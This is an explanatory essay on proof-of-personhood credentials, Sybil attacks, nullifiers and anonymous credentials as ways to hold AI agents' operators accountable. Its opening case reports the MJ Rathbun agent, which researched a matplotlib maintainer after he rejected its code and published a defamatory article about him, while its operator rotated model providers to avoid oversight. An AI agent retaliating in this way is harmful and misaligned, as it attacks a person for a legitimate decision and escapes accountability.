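# Proof-of-Personhood Credentials and the Accountability of AI Agents

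## Personhood, anonymity and the two meanings of accountability

Proof of personhood is any procedure that shows that an account belongs to a human who holds no other account in the same system. It usually results in a personhood credential, which an issuer gives to each person only once in digital form and which proves personhood without revealing a name. Online votes and forums were an early use, since one person with fifty accounts can swamp either. More recently, designers have turned to these credentials for AI agents, software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as buying, posting or calling other services, with little step-by-step human direction. Because an agent cannot be jailed, accountability has to fall on its operator (some sources say "principal"), the person or organisation that deploys the agent and should answer for it. The open question is whether a personhood credential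 can connect an agent to one responsible operator while that operator stays anonymous.

### An agent with no known operator

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The change addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the maintainers want every contribution to have a human behind it who understands the code. The agent then searched the web for personal information about Shambaugh and published an article of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity.

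Shambaugh could not find out whose agent it was. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no company could look up the customer or switch the agent off. Setting up an OpenClaw agent requires no identification, and a GitHub account, which the agent used to submit its code, requires little more than an email address. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that whoever deployed the agent was responsible in theory, but that finding the computer it ran on was impossible in practice. He later charted the agent's activity and found that it had been active for 59 hours without a break and had published the article eight hours in.

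The operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called it a "social experiment" and had rotated between models from different providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator voluntarily apologised to Shambaugh and denied having ordered the article or read it before publication, but had let the agent run for six days after it appeared.

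Most AI agents visit websites without verified identification. Stojan (2026) reports in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* that Arkose Labs found no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented in 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate. Arkose sells bot detection and classified the sessions itself, so the exact figure deserves little trust, but even a large error would leave most agents unidentified.

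### Exclusion and tracing

People who ask for accountability in such a case may want either exclusion or tracing. Exclusion means limiting or banning whoever is behind an account, without needing their name. Tracing means finding out the name of the operator behind an action.

Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, illustrate the difference with a masquerade ball. When a guest called Bob breaks the rules, the organisers can unmask him in front of everyone, which exposes him to reprisals in the outside world, or throw him out with his mask still on. Throwing him out works only because the ball admits no latecomers; otherwise Bob could change costume and walk back in. Ford and Strauss conclude that people blame anonymity for a problem that disposable identities cause. For example, a spammer with a free email account does not fear a ban because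 he can open another account for free.

Disposable identities also disadvantage honest people. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed that a community can still sustain a good deal of cooperation when anyone can get a new identity, but it does so by treating newcomers poorly until they have earned trust. Honest newcomers receive the same treatment as cheats who return under a new identity.

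A system can allow a person to be permanently banned without allowing a court to identify them, or the reverse. If it gives each person one pseudonym and never records a name, moderators can ban a user for good, but no court can learn who that user is from the system's records. If a platform instead checks every customer's passport, seals the copies for the police, and lets each customer open any number of accounts, a court can get the name behind any account. However, a moderator without access to the sealed files can ban one account but cannot recognise the same customer in another.

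When an AI agent misbehaves, it matters whether a ban applies to the agent's account or to its operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" close a firm to escape its debts and start again under a new name. If the MJ Rathbun account had been banned, its operator could have replaced it in a few minutes. Banning the operator from GitHub would have been harder to get around, provided that the operator had only one way to gain access.

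Exclusion may be all a website needs to stop abuse that depends on volume. Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), which sketches a system of anonymous access tokens for browsers, argues that bots cause harm by operating beyond human scale, so a site doesn't need to know who a visitor is if it knows the visitor stays under a rate limit. That seems right for comment spam. Rate limiting does little for Shambaugh, because the attack on him was a single article, which an agent held to one human's pace could have published.

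Lawyers tend to use "accountability" to mean tracing. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call tying every AI action to some human principal "thin" identification, and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. They argue that the law must find that person before it can decide whether to hold them liable. They also think thin identification is insufficient, because operators do not fully control what their agents do. Vendors of agent-identity products have mostly chosen tracing too. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes "no anonymous agents" as a baseline requirement in the industry. Some designs aim between the two remedies and keep a name hidden until a set condition releases it. Anonymous credentials that expose a user who exceeds a limit do this mathematically, while China's national identity layer for AI agents does it by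 escrow, with institutions holding the identity.

### Establishing that a person is unique

Banning an account doesn't exclude the person behind it if that person can get another credential. The general problem is called a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many by holding many identities. Since Douceur proved in 2002 that identities can be multiplied, designers have looked for something outside the network that a person cannot multiply, and they have settled on four candidates.

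Biometric systems measure a part of the body, such as the iris, and compare the result with the records of everyone already enrolled. Document systems accept each passport or national identity card only once. In vouching systems, existing members confirm that a newcomer is a real and separate person. Same-moment tests require everyone to appear or solve a task at the same time, because nobody can be in two places at once.

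Ford and Strauss favour the same-moment test. They propose a yearly party, held everywhere on the same day, where each attendee receives a certificate and a hand stamp that takes a few days to wear off. The certificate lets its holder open one account on each participating service. Ford and Strauss consider documents a poor substitute because some people hold passports from several countries and others have no papers at all. Their own scheme relies on trusting the organisers, since dishonest ones could print more certificates than there were guests.

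Mozilla's proposal requires less, because a rate limit needs only something scarce that an attacker cannot cheaply replicate, such as a paid subscription or a phone number. One person can still buy three phone numbers, so scarcity makes extra identities cost money but does not limit each person to one.

### The cryptographic tools

A key pair is two matching numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the exact wording. Two messages with valid signatures under one key come from someone with access to the same private key. A public key can thus serve as a pseudonym, as *Is-A-Person Credentials* (1993), an early proposal for proving personhood online, assumed. But anybody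 can make as many pseudonyms as they want without coordinating with anyone, as the technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker explains. A key can link messages to each other, but it isn't evidence that a unique human, or any human, signed them.

An issuer has to vouch for the key's owner, but an ordinary signed certificate would let every service that sees it recognise the owner. An anonymous credential avoids this because its holder can prove that a signed statement is valid without showing the signature or being recognised. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) traces the idea to the cryptographer David Chaum in 1985. A blind signature is the simplest related technique. The user's software picks a random number and disguises it, the issuer signs the disguised number, and the software removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a number the issuer never saw. The result is a token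 that can be used once. A full anonymous credential can be used more than once, because the holder keeps the signature and presents only a proof of having it each time. Unlinkability means that two uses cannot be recognised as coming from the same holder.

The proof is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cloudflare gives the example of a prepaid balance. A customer with a balance of 12 may want to show that it has not fallen below zero without disclosing the amount. The customer's software writes 12 in binary, as 1100, and seals the four digits in a mathematical form that hides them. It then proves that every sealed digit is a 0 or a 1, and that 8×1 + 4×1 + 2×0 + 1×0 equals the sealed balance. No set of such digits adds up to a negative number, so a customer in debt cannot produce the proof.

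Unlinkability makes it hard to enforce one account per person, because a service that cannot recognise a returning holder cannot detect when that holder signs up twice. The usual remedy is a nullifier, a number computed from a holder's secret and a context, which reveals repeated use in that context without identifying the holder. The computation uses a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same number, a slightly different input gives an unrelated one, and nobody can feasibly work out the input from the number.

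Suppose Maria's phone holds a long random secret, *s*. When she joins service A, the phone computes

nullifier = H(*s*, "service A")

and gets, say, 7302. (The short numbers are invented; real ones run to dozens of digits.) If she tries to open another account there, the phone gets 7302 again, and service A already has that number on file. For service B the phone computes H(*s*, "service B") and gets 1958. Should the two services compare records, one has 7302 and the other 1958, and without *s* they cannot tell that the numbers belong together. The secret has to be random for this to hold. If *s* were Maria's phone number, the services could hash every possible phone number with both names and find the match in an afternoon.

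Nothing so far prevents Maria from sending an invented number. Semaphore, an open-source protocol for proving group membership anonymously, uses a zero-knowledge proof to reject such numbers. Each member of the group has an entry in a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses a long list into one short value. According to the protocol's documentation, Maria must prove that her secret corresponds to an entry in the tree, without revealing which one, and that hashing the same secret with the context produces the nullifier she sent.

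If Maria's agent misbehaves on service A, the service blocks 7302. It has excluded her without learning her name, and service B hears nothing of it. The ban is only as durable as the secret, though. People lose phones, and an issuer that lets Maria replace *s* also gives her a new nullifier and a clean record, unless it carries old bans over. The choice of context matters as well. With "service A, 5 December" in place of "service A", the number changes every day, so the service cannot connect Maria's visits from one day to the next, and a ban on the number expires at midnight. (Cloudflare uses "nullifier" for something else, a random number that marks a token as spent.)

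In delegation, an operator signs a grant that lets an agent act or present a credential on the operator's behalf. Maria might sign a statement that the agent with a certain public key may spend up to €50 on books until Friday. The agent signs its orders with its own private key, and the bookshop checks both signatures. In longer chains, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity*, each further grant must narrow the permissions, so a sub-agent cannot spend €100 under Maria's €50 grant. A plain grant of this sort shows Maria's public key to every shop, so her purchases can be linked. Mozilla's design instead lets the agent carry its user's anonymous credential, and the user bears the consequences of the agent's behaviour.

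Revocation means withdrawing a credential or a grant before its normal end. A service that sees nullifiers can block one, but if visits are fully unlinkable, it has nothing to block. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft internet standard by Rescorla and Barnes, therefore supports rate limits for individual agents but not deny lists or auditing of what a bot has done. Mozilla and Cloudflare describe a partial solution in which the server takes the credential at each visit and returns a new one, or returns nothing to shut the visitor out. Cloudflare acknowledges that the server then has to decide based on a single request, while attacks often become visible only across many. A hidden counter inside the credential helps, since suspicious requests can use it up faster than ordinary ones.

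Short expiry dates similarly limit agents whose operators have died, lost interest or lost control. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent cut off from its principal loses its authority when its credential expires or when it goes too long without checking in, and participating services then refuse it. The scheme would block an agent such as MJ Rathbun, which needed no credential to begin with, only on sites that required one.

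### Five tests

Five questions separate what a personhood system can do for an agent's victim from what it cannot:

- Uniqueness: is there one credential per human?
- Binding: is this agent bound to that credential?
- Unlinkability: can services link its uses?
- Non-transferability: can the credential be lent?
- Recourse: can a harmed person get redress?

A system can establish uniqueness without establishing binding. MJ Rathbun's operator could have held a valid personhood credential and still run the agent through accounts unconnected to it. Binding is often weak in ordinary business practice too. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to call a service. When several agents share a key, the key does not identify which one acted. Uniqueness also does not limit how many agents each person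 deploys. One person may deploy a thousand, and a service that wants to limit them has to count them all against the same credential.

Anonymity damages accountability most when people lend their credentials. An anonymous credential is designed to give a service nothing like a passport photograph to compare with the user, so the service cannot tell when the credential has changed hands. The lender may become a straw operator, a real, verified person whom someone pays, tricks or forces to stand as operator for someone else's agents. Fear of a ban might deter lenders, but nullifiers weaken that fear. If service A blocks a lender's number, their standing on service B is unaffected, so a lender who never uses service A loses nothing.

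Recourse is the hardest of the five to satisfy, and a name does not guarantee it. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents as of April 2026, and in December Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) still found essential gaps, especially over the liability of model developers. Recourse is harder still without a name. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a user who hides behind a VPN or a shell company and concludes that, to preserve any deterrent, the law would have to hold the AI, its developer or its deployer responsible, though it is unclear how.

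*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that agents could be required to have registered capital or insurance against the damage they cause. A victim could then collect compensation without anyone tracing the operator. Such a fund could have paid Shambaugh damages if a tribunal had been willing to rule on a defamation claim against a defendant it could not name.

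## Douceur's 2002 proof that identities can be multiplied

*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, is about computers rather than people. Peer-to-peer systems, in which users' own machines do the work of a central server, rely on redundancy for protection. For example, a user might store copies of a file on five strangers' machines so that no single stranger can destroy it. But if the five strangers are really one machine using five names, that machine can destroy every copy. Douceur asked whether a computer can determine, from messages alone, that two names belong to different machines. He concluded that in a large network this is practically impossible unless a trusted authority certifies the names.

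### Entities and identities

Douceur's model distinguishes entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names they present to each other. Each entity has one connection to a communication cloud, which delivers every message to everyone within a fixed time. Correct entities follow the rules and present one identity each. Faulty entities can do anything their resources allow, including presenting extra identities. An identity can be as simple as the hash of a public key. Outsiders cannot forge such an identity, but an entity can easily create many of them.

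Douceur deliberately chose assumptions that favour the defenders. In his model, messages always arrive, nobody can jam the network, and cryptography works. A defence that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on the real internet. He did, however, exclude direct cables between entities, because a cable to a particular machine already identifies it.

Without a trusted agency, an entity has two ways to decide whether to accept a newcomer. In direct validation, the entity tests the newcomer on its own. In indirect validation, it relies on identities it has already accepted to vouch for the newcomer. Douceur proved two lemmas, or preliminary results, about each method.

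### The four lemmas

Direct validation requires a task that one machine could not complete under two names. In one of Douceur's examples, the tester sends a random number and asks for two more, chosen so that the hash of all three joined ends in a certain number of zero bits. The puzzle can be solved only by trial and error, and each additional zero bit doubles the work, but the tester can check an answer with a single hash. A tester could instead make each newcomer store a large file, or accept only replies that arrive within a short window.

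The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to pass. An attacker with 50 times that machine's resources can therefore pass it 50 times and present 50 identities. In general, the number of identities an attacker can present is its resources divided by the minimum needed to pass. A harder test lowers that number only by shutting out the weakest honest machines.

Even that limit holds only if every identity takes the test at the same time. If the tester examines newcomers one after another, an attacker can use the same computer to solve each puzzle under a different name and create any number of identities. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for excerpts from the file, but the file then occupies most of the newcomer's disk for as long as the test continues. *Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) addresses the same weakness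 with short, timed tasks that a human must keep solving for each identity. An identity then takes human effort to keep as well as to create, but only for as long as AI systems cannot do the tasks.

Suppose a machine validates newcomers indirectly, accepting any that four accepted identities vouch for. Four colluding attackers can then admit as many invented identities as they like. A single attacker with five times the minimum resources can do the same by passing the direct test under four names and having those four vouch for the rest. Douceur proves that when *q* identities must vouch, attackers can create unlimited identities if they either number at least *q* or together have the resources of *q* minimal machines plus one more for each attacker. Requiring 40 identities to vouch instead of four raises the resources needed for the first forgeries but does not limit how many follow.

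The last lemma covers validators that do not coordinate when they test newcomers. Suppose there are 1,000 honest validators, and other entities accept any newcomer that four of them vouch for. An attacker with only the minimum resources can divide the validators into 250 groups of four and pass each group's tests at a different time under a different name. Every validator correctly observes one machine passing one test, but the attacker ends up with 250 accepted identities. In general, the attacker gets |C|/*q* identities, rounded down, where |C| is the number of correct entities and *q* is the number of vouchers required, so adding honest validators gives the attacker more identities. Two such attackers would hold 500 of the network's 1,500 identities, which could defeat a classical fault-tolerant system because these systems require fewer than a third of participants to be faulty.

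### What the conclusion rests on

Douceur listed the conditions under which a network could do without an authority. All entities would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to validate all identities at the same time, and a newcomer would need more vouchers than there are faulty entities in the system. He judged these conditions unrealistic in a large network. Unlike his mathematical lemmas, this judgement is an empirical claim that a designer can dispute. It is hard to dispute for computers, since a data centre has vastly more computing power than a phone. People are more equal because each has only one body, so same-moment tests, such as Ford and Strauss's yearly party or the online ceremonies of the Idena network, have some chance of working without a central register.

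The authority has to be "logically" central, meaning that everyone relies on the same answer about who is who, even if several offices provide it. It need not call itself an authority. Douceur's examples include VeriSign, a company that issued certificates, and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. A storage system called CFS identified each machine partly by a hash of its internet address, so it implicitly relied on ICANN. Douceur warned that proposed privacy extensions to internet addressing would remove much of the central allocation that CFS depended on. Nothing in his proof prevents a bad authority from registering one person twice or inventing people.

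### Vouching among people

Douceur warned that vouching could not replace an authority. BrightID and Proof of Humanity, two personhood systems built on vouching, added safeguards to try to contain the problem.

BrightID launched in January 2019. When two users connect, both sign a record of the connection, and these records form a social graph. BrightID's *Universal Proof of Uniqueness* (2020) proposed analysing the graph's shape instead of counting how many people vouch for each user. An attacker can create thousands of accounts and connect them to each other, but needs real people to connect them to the honest part of the network. SybilRank, the algorithm on which BrightID based some of its research, starts from "seeds", people whom the project trusts in advance, and spreads trust outwards along the connections. A large cluster of fake accounts with only a few links to honest users therefore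 receives little trust.

The defence depends on honest users refusing to connect to fakes. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review of personhood systems, notes that people can fully trust only those they know directly, which limits how far a web of trust can extend. BrightID also had trouble verifying enough people. When an app that gave away cryptocurrency grew rapidly, the project added a simpler check that looked only for a connection to a seed group, according to BrightID's *Sybil Detection Updates*.

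According to BrightID's *Meets Verification*, newcomers joined a scheduled Zoom call, showed their faces and answered any questions from the host. One connection with the host was enough to verify them. About 73,000 people passed, and apps that used BrightID checked nothing else. BrightID's *Seed Groups* describes a body of the project's initiators and experienced hosts that decided who could become a host, so BrightID had in effect acquired a central authority.

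But the authority had no shared record of faces. BrightID left names and photographs on the phones of the people who connected, which protected privacy but meant that one host could not look up whom another had verified. The project itself described a "split-personality" attack, in which a person creates several accounts and has a different circle of friends verify each one. Douceur's timing lemma describes the same weakness, with validators in the role of the friends.

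In a 2023 reply to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, BrightID's founder called the video calls a stop-gap. He wrote that most users had no interest in helping to verify others, that expanding the group of hosts "just hasn't happened", and that some people had sold their accounts because they did not know what the accounts were. Sellers could recover their accounts with help from friends, which should discourage buyers, but only if sellers know they can do this. His remedy was Aura, which leaves vouching to a small group of committed volunteers who lose influence if they make mistakes. Human Passport, which combines several kinds of evidence to score how likely an account is to belong to a unique human, stopped counting BrightID in January 2026.

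Proof of Humanity keeps a public list of people, stored on the Ethereum blockchain. Applicants post their name, a photograph and a video, pay a deposit, and need one existing member to vouch for them. According to the *Proof of Humanity FAQ* from Kleros, the online arbitration project that settles the list's disputes, anyone then has 3.5 days to challenge the application. If the challenger proves a duplicate or a stolen identity, the members who vouched for the applicant lose their own places. A vouch counts for only one applicant at a time, and registrations expire after a year. The founders chose the first members by hand.

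With only one voucher required, a single dishonest member could start a chain of fake accounts that vouch for each other. The one-at-a-time rule slows the chain but doesn't stop it. If every account vouched for another every 3.5 days, one account could become 1,024 in 35 days. The attacker would also get each deposit back after registration and could reuse it for the next fake. The main obstacle is the public video, because each fake needs a face that nobody can match to an earlier entry. Users give up anonymity, since the list publicly connects their names and faces to their wallet addresses. BrightID's blind signatures protect its users' anonymity better.

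Public videos help only if someone checks them. *Proof-of-Social-Capital* (2025) argues that undetected duplicates become more plausible as the registry grows. A post on the project's forum, *On PoHs ugly judicial underbelly and a way forward*, pointed out that nobody earned a reward for challenging a profile after registration, so someone who spotted a deepfake would do better to wait until the profile came up for renewal, up to a year later. The post also warned that a well-funded organiser could recruit enough real people to triple the registry, which then had fewer than 20,000 members.

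*Explicit Sybil Resistance* (greenlucid, 2022) reported that some members had "farmed" accounts or registered relatives while keeping control of the keys to those accounts. Each face was genuine and appeared only once, so comparing videos could not expose the fraud. Because nobody can prove who holds a private key, the proposal asked the registry to reject such accounts on strong circumstantial evidence. Members voted 257 to 176 to take it forward. Even a perfect count of humans would not have prevented this abuse. A relative whose account ran someone else's AI agent would be a straw operator.

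### Why counting agents does not work

An AI agent has no body to photograph or scan. Its operator can copy it at almost no cost and run the copies on rented computers, so the number of agents depends more on the operator's budget than on how many people are involved.

This has already happened on a public registry. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, where anyone can register an agent and rate other people's. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains from the launch in January to 13 May 2026. On Ethereum, transactions that registered several agents at once made up 2.6% of registration transactions but created 48.3% of the agents, with the largest registering 182. Only 3% of the Ethereum agents both had a valid registration file and listed a service,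 and the highest share on any of the three blockchains was 15%.

The ratings were no more reliable. The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can rate them from another wallet. Depending on the blockchain, Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers for coordinated Sybil behaviour. They put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

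Counting wallets instead of agents doesn't solve the problem. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum, but some large holders register agents on behalf of others, so a few operators don't necessarily control most of them. An account associated with the Nookplot platform received 6,975 agents on the Base blockchain and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. Those addresses could belong to thousands of people or to a handful, since one person can open any number of wallets.

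Another option is to identify agents by how they work. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes fingerprints of an agent's algorithm and behaviour, along with a cryptographic identity and a record of delegated liability. A fingerprint might reveal that an agent has changed, but it is a poor way to count operators, because two strangers can run the same free model and one operator can switch between several, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Comparing agents' reports has similar limits. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that reports alone cannot always show whether agents observed something independently or reworded a single observation. Independent observations can produce identical reports, and reworded versions of one observation can look unrelated.

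In *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising payments between agents, honest agents limit how much trust they extend through each connection. Everything behind a connection shares its limit, so a thousand fake agents there get no more than one would, and the design does not need to count identities. This can contain losses, but it does not identify who is responsible or prevent that person from connecting somewhere else.

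Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, list "Sybil-Resistant Agent Identity" as an open problem. They found no current standard that prevents one operator from running many agents that appear independent. They suggest basing uniqueness on model fingerprints, collateral or attestations from operators, preferably without trusting a single registrar. Under Douceur's first lemma, collateral doesn't ensure uniqueness, because an operator who can afford 50 deposits can have 50 identities. Attestations are more promising, but a service that relies on them still has to know whether two operators are the same person.

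Douceur's proof allows for a trusted authority that verifies that identities belong to different people. If the authority gives each human one credential, as World ID aims to do with iris scans, nobody can get more credentials by buying more computers. Companies would need separate treatment, because one person can set up several of them.

Otsuka and colleagues describe a related proposal from an industry group on non-human identities, which wants an authoritative registry that identifies an owner of record for every agent identity. Douceur's argument only requires an authority to ensure that each entity has one identity, and the authority need not reveal whose identity it is.

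## The 2024 personhood-credentials proposal

An authority that certifies people gains power over them, since it can turn applicants away and keep records on everyone it accepts. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed spreading that power over several issuers, which could be governments, companies or non-profits. Each issuer would give a person one anonymous credential. When the paper appeared in August 2024, MIT News reported that its authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT and other companies and universities.

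The 2024 personhood-credentials paper had ties to World ID, an existing personhood system. An employee of Tools for Humanity, the company that led World ID's development, contributed ideas to the paper, and Sam Altman co-founded both that company and OpenAI, where some of the paper's authors worked. The paper disclosed these links and said it was not endorsing any particular system. Its authors disagreed about whether to rely on government documents, biometrics or vouching, so they set out requirements and left the method open.

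### Deception at scale

Adler and colleagues worry mainly about AI accounts that pass for people and cost little to run. One such account does limited damage, but thousands can make a fringe opinion look popular. As an early example, they cite the nearly 18 million bot-generated comments that the US Federal Communications Commission received in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality.

*Personhood Credentials* finds the existing defences inadequate. Software that detects AI-generated text misses a network of accounts that only reposts what real people have written. Identity checks reveal more than a service needs to know, and AI can forge a selfie of someone holding a driving licence.

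Later evidence supports their concern. Porcelli cites a program in *Clear Human Web* (2026) that passes every challenge in one version of Google's reCAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs. In a survey for *RealityTest* (2026), 301 of 503 UK adults recalled being unsure whether they were dealing with an AI or a human.

### Enrolment and use

The proposal has two core requirements. First, each issuer must aim to give a person only one credential, and must limit theft and transfer through expiry dates or repeated checks on the holder. Second, the holder must use a different pseudonym with each service, and nobody should be able to link these pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

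Adler and colleagues sketch one way to meet both requirements. Suppose Maria applies to an issuer that accepts passports. The issuer checks that her passport is genuine and that nobody has enrolled with it before. Her phone generates a key pair and keeps the private key, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials. The issuer must keep the passport number to refuse a second application, but it does not have to record which public key belongs to that passport.

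When Maria joins a service, her phone proves in zero knowledge that her private key matches a public key on the list, and sends a nullifier so that the service can count the accounts she opens. A service can allow more than one account per person. For example, a forum could let each person have three accounts that other users cannot link to each other.

The issuer has seen Maria's passport and knows she has a credential, but it learns nothing when she uses the credential. The service learns that she holds a valid credential from that issuer and whether she has used it there before. Even if the two pool their records, they cannot match her passport number to her nullifier without her private key.

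They might identify Maria in other ways. According to the proposal, the time of issue can connect a person to a credential, and websites can still track people through their browsers. If Maria enrols at 14:02 and the service gains only one new user at 14:03, the timing would probably reveal that the user is Maria, despite the cryptography.

If Maria loses her phone, an issuer that has not recorded which key is hers cannot tell which one to cancel. Proposed remedies include backup codes, hardware tokens, encrypted records, and expiry dates short enough that she can wait for her next credential. Short expiry also limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but renewing with a new private key lifts old bans unless the system carries them over.

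### Vouching for an AI agent

Adler and colleagues describe a form of deception in which an agent admits to being AI but claims to represent a user who does not exist. They imagine a marketplace called TradeHub, where AI assistants post listings and negotiate on behalf of users. Personhood credentials would let TradeHub check that an assistant has a real person behind it without learning who that person is. If the assistant caused harm and its principal failed to address it, the site could suspend the principal, who would then be unable to verify any agents there for some time.

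The site could also recognise that several agents have the same principal. That would expose a buyer who uses five agents to make low offers in the hope of lowering the seller's price.

The paper suggests that verifying AI agents could work even if it were voluntary. People with nothing to hide would have a reason to verify their agents, so others would become suspicious of unverified ones. But the paper also raises the concern that people who choose not to verify themselves will have their opinions discounted. It would be hard to get the benefit without the harm, because a service often cannot tell whether an unverified account belongs to a person or an agent.

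The paper does not solve the problem of liability. In a footnote, the authors explain that many legal proposals would hold humans liable for some of the harm their agents cause. These proposals assume that a victim can sue the principal, who therefore has to be identifiable, "which a PHC [personhood credential] alone does not achieve". The authors do not recommend any of these proposals or specify what counts as failing to address a harm, who decides, how long a suspension lasts, or how an agent would present its principal's credential. They expect that some services will need to know exactly who the principal is and that a fuller system for verifying agents will probably be necessary.

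Suspending MJ Rathbun's operator from GitHub would therefore have left Shambaugh with no named person to sue. Arbel and colleagues would solve this problem by giving up the operator's anonymity. They propose that AI agents act through an "A-corp", a company run by AI systems but owned by identifiable humans. Each action would carry the company's digital certificate, and a victim could sue the company, which would have its own assets.

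### Five issuers, five accounts

Adler and colleagues reject a system with a single issuer because anyone who objected to the issuer's methods would have to accept them or go without a credential. They also reject letting each person hold unlimited credentials, which would make it impossible to limit what each person does. As a compromise, they propose several issuers, each with a limit of one credential per person, so that a person can hold several credentials but not an unlimited number.

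Suppose a service accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential. Maria enrols with all five. Each credential has its own secret, so the service receives five unrelated nullifiers and counts five people. If it bans one account, she has four left. If it allows ten AI agents per account, she can run 50.

Porcelli gives a general formula for the number of visitors that one person can appear to be on a site in a given period:

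*N* ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₙ

Here *k*₁ is the number of anonymous tokens that the first issuer allows each person, and the other terms are the limits of the other issuers the site accepts. Five issuers that each allow one token give a maximum of five. If one of them raises its limit to 20, the maximum becomes 24. The formula assumes that every issuer is honest. A single issuer that signs without checking can let in any number of fake people at every site that accepts it.

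Adler and colleagues argue that a limit of three credentials per person is not ideal but is much better than 100. That is reasonable for spam, where the damage depends on volume, but even five credentials per person can distort a vote. Suppose 10,000 people vote with one credential each and another 500 vote with five each. Those 500 are less than 5% of the voters but cast 20% of the votes.

One remedy is for services to choose issuers whose members do not overlap. If five states each issued credentials only to their own residents, few people could get more than one. Another is for issuers that rely on the same identity card to check privately whether an applicant has already used it with any of them. This could reduce Maria's five accounts to one, but people who chose one issuer to avoid another might then have to deal with both. The proposal leaves the details to further research. A service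 could also accept only one issuer, but this would exclude everyone who cannot or will not enrol with it.

### Theft, power and exclusion

Limiting how many credentials a person can have does not stop people from selling them, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that transfer is difficult to prevent. They expect a limited supply to raise the price, since a person with only one credential gives up more by selling it. If a service let each credential verify any number of accounts, they would expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them over to AI. Humans are already paid a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs for bots. Adler and colleagues suggest expiry dates and repeated checks on the holder, but the checks are hard to carry out without compromising privacy.

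Having several issuers limits the power of each one, but a few large issuers and services could still dominate. An issuer might choose which services can use its credentials, and a service could enforce controversial rules more effectively because banned users could not easily return. The proposal recommends audits, published source code, democratic oversight, collecting as little data as possible, and a right to be forgotten for people who no longer trust an issuer. If the issuer deleted everything, however, it could not recognise someone who enrolled again, and so could not enforce the one-credential limit.

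Credential systems based on identity documents would initially exclude many people. "Personhood Credentials" cites estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential, and a hostile government could deny one to dissidents. The paper argues that essential services should remain available to everyone and suggests using the credentials for optional features rather than basic access. It also notes that a system that doesn't require documents could reach people whom existing digital identity schemes leave out.

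### What users accepted and feared

In *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) describe what they believe is the first user study of these credentials. In October 2024 they interviewed 23 people for about 90 minutes each. Ten lived in the United States, twelve in the EU or the UK, and one in New Zealand. The participants watched an explanatory video, discussed six situations in which they might have to verify themselves, and sketched systems they would like to use. They then completed a short survey about which evidence and issuers they preferred.

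Most participants trusted governments more than any other issuer, followed by non-profits. They generally preferred to enrol with a government identity document, except for social media and AI chatbots. Some found private companies acceptable for those uses, and one woman said she would not let the government add "another layer of surveillance" to social media. Another participant, who earned money from online surveys, hoped the credentials would keep out bots that took her survey places, and a gamer wanted to stop meeting bots in matches.

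Many of the participants' fears concerned things they could not check. One had heard of World ID's iris scans and assumed that the company must keep some of the data if it could recognise her later. She preferred email because she knew what information it involved. Another feared that a small group of issuers would abuse its power. Several worried about people selling or sharing credentials, and five suggested regular biometric checks or re-authentication at random times.

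Some participants' suggestions would undermine the proposal's privacy protections. Three wanted a single issuer, which Adler and colleagues reject because it would have too much power. A participant who preferred several issuers wanted each to hold a synchronised copy of users' information to spot misuse. That would give every issuer the kind of record the proposal is meant to avoid creating.

The sample was small and unusually well educated, with 87% of participants holding a bachelor's degree and 65% having a background in technology. None of them tried a working credential. The six situations included opening a bank account and passing an employment background check, which normally require a name, so a preference for passports there is weak evidence of what people want from an anonymous credential. None of the situations involved vouching for an AI agent, so the study does not show whether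 people would risk their own access to a service over an agent's behaviour.

### Criticism and adoption

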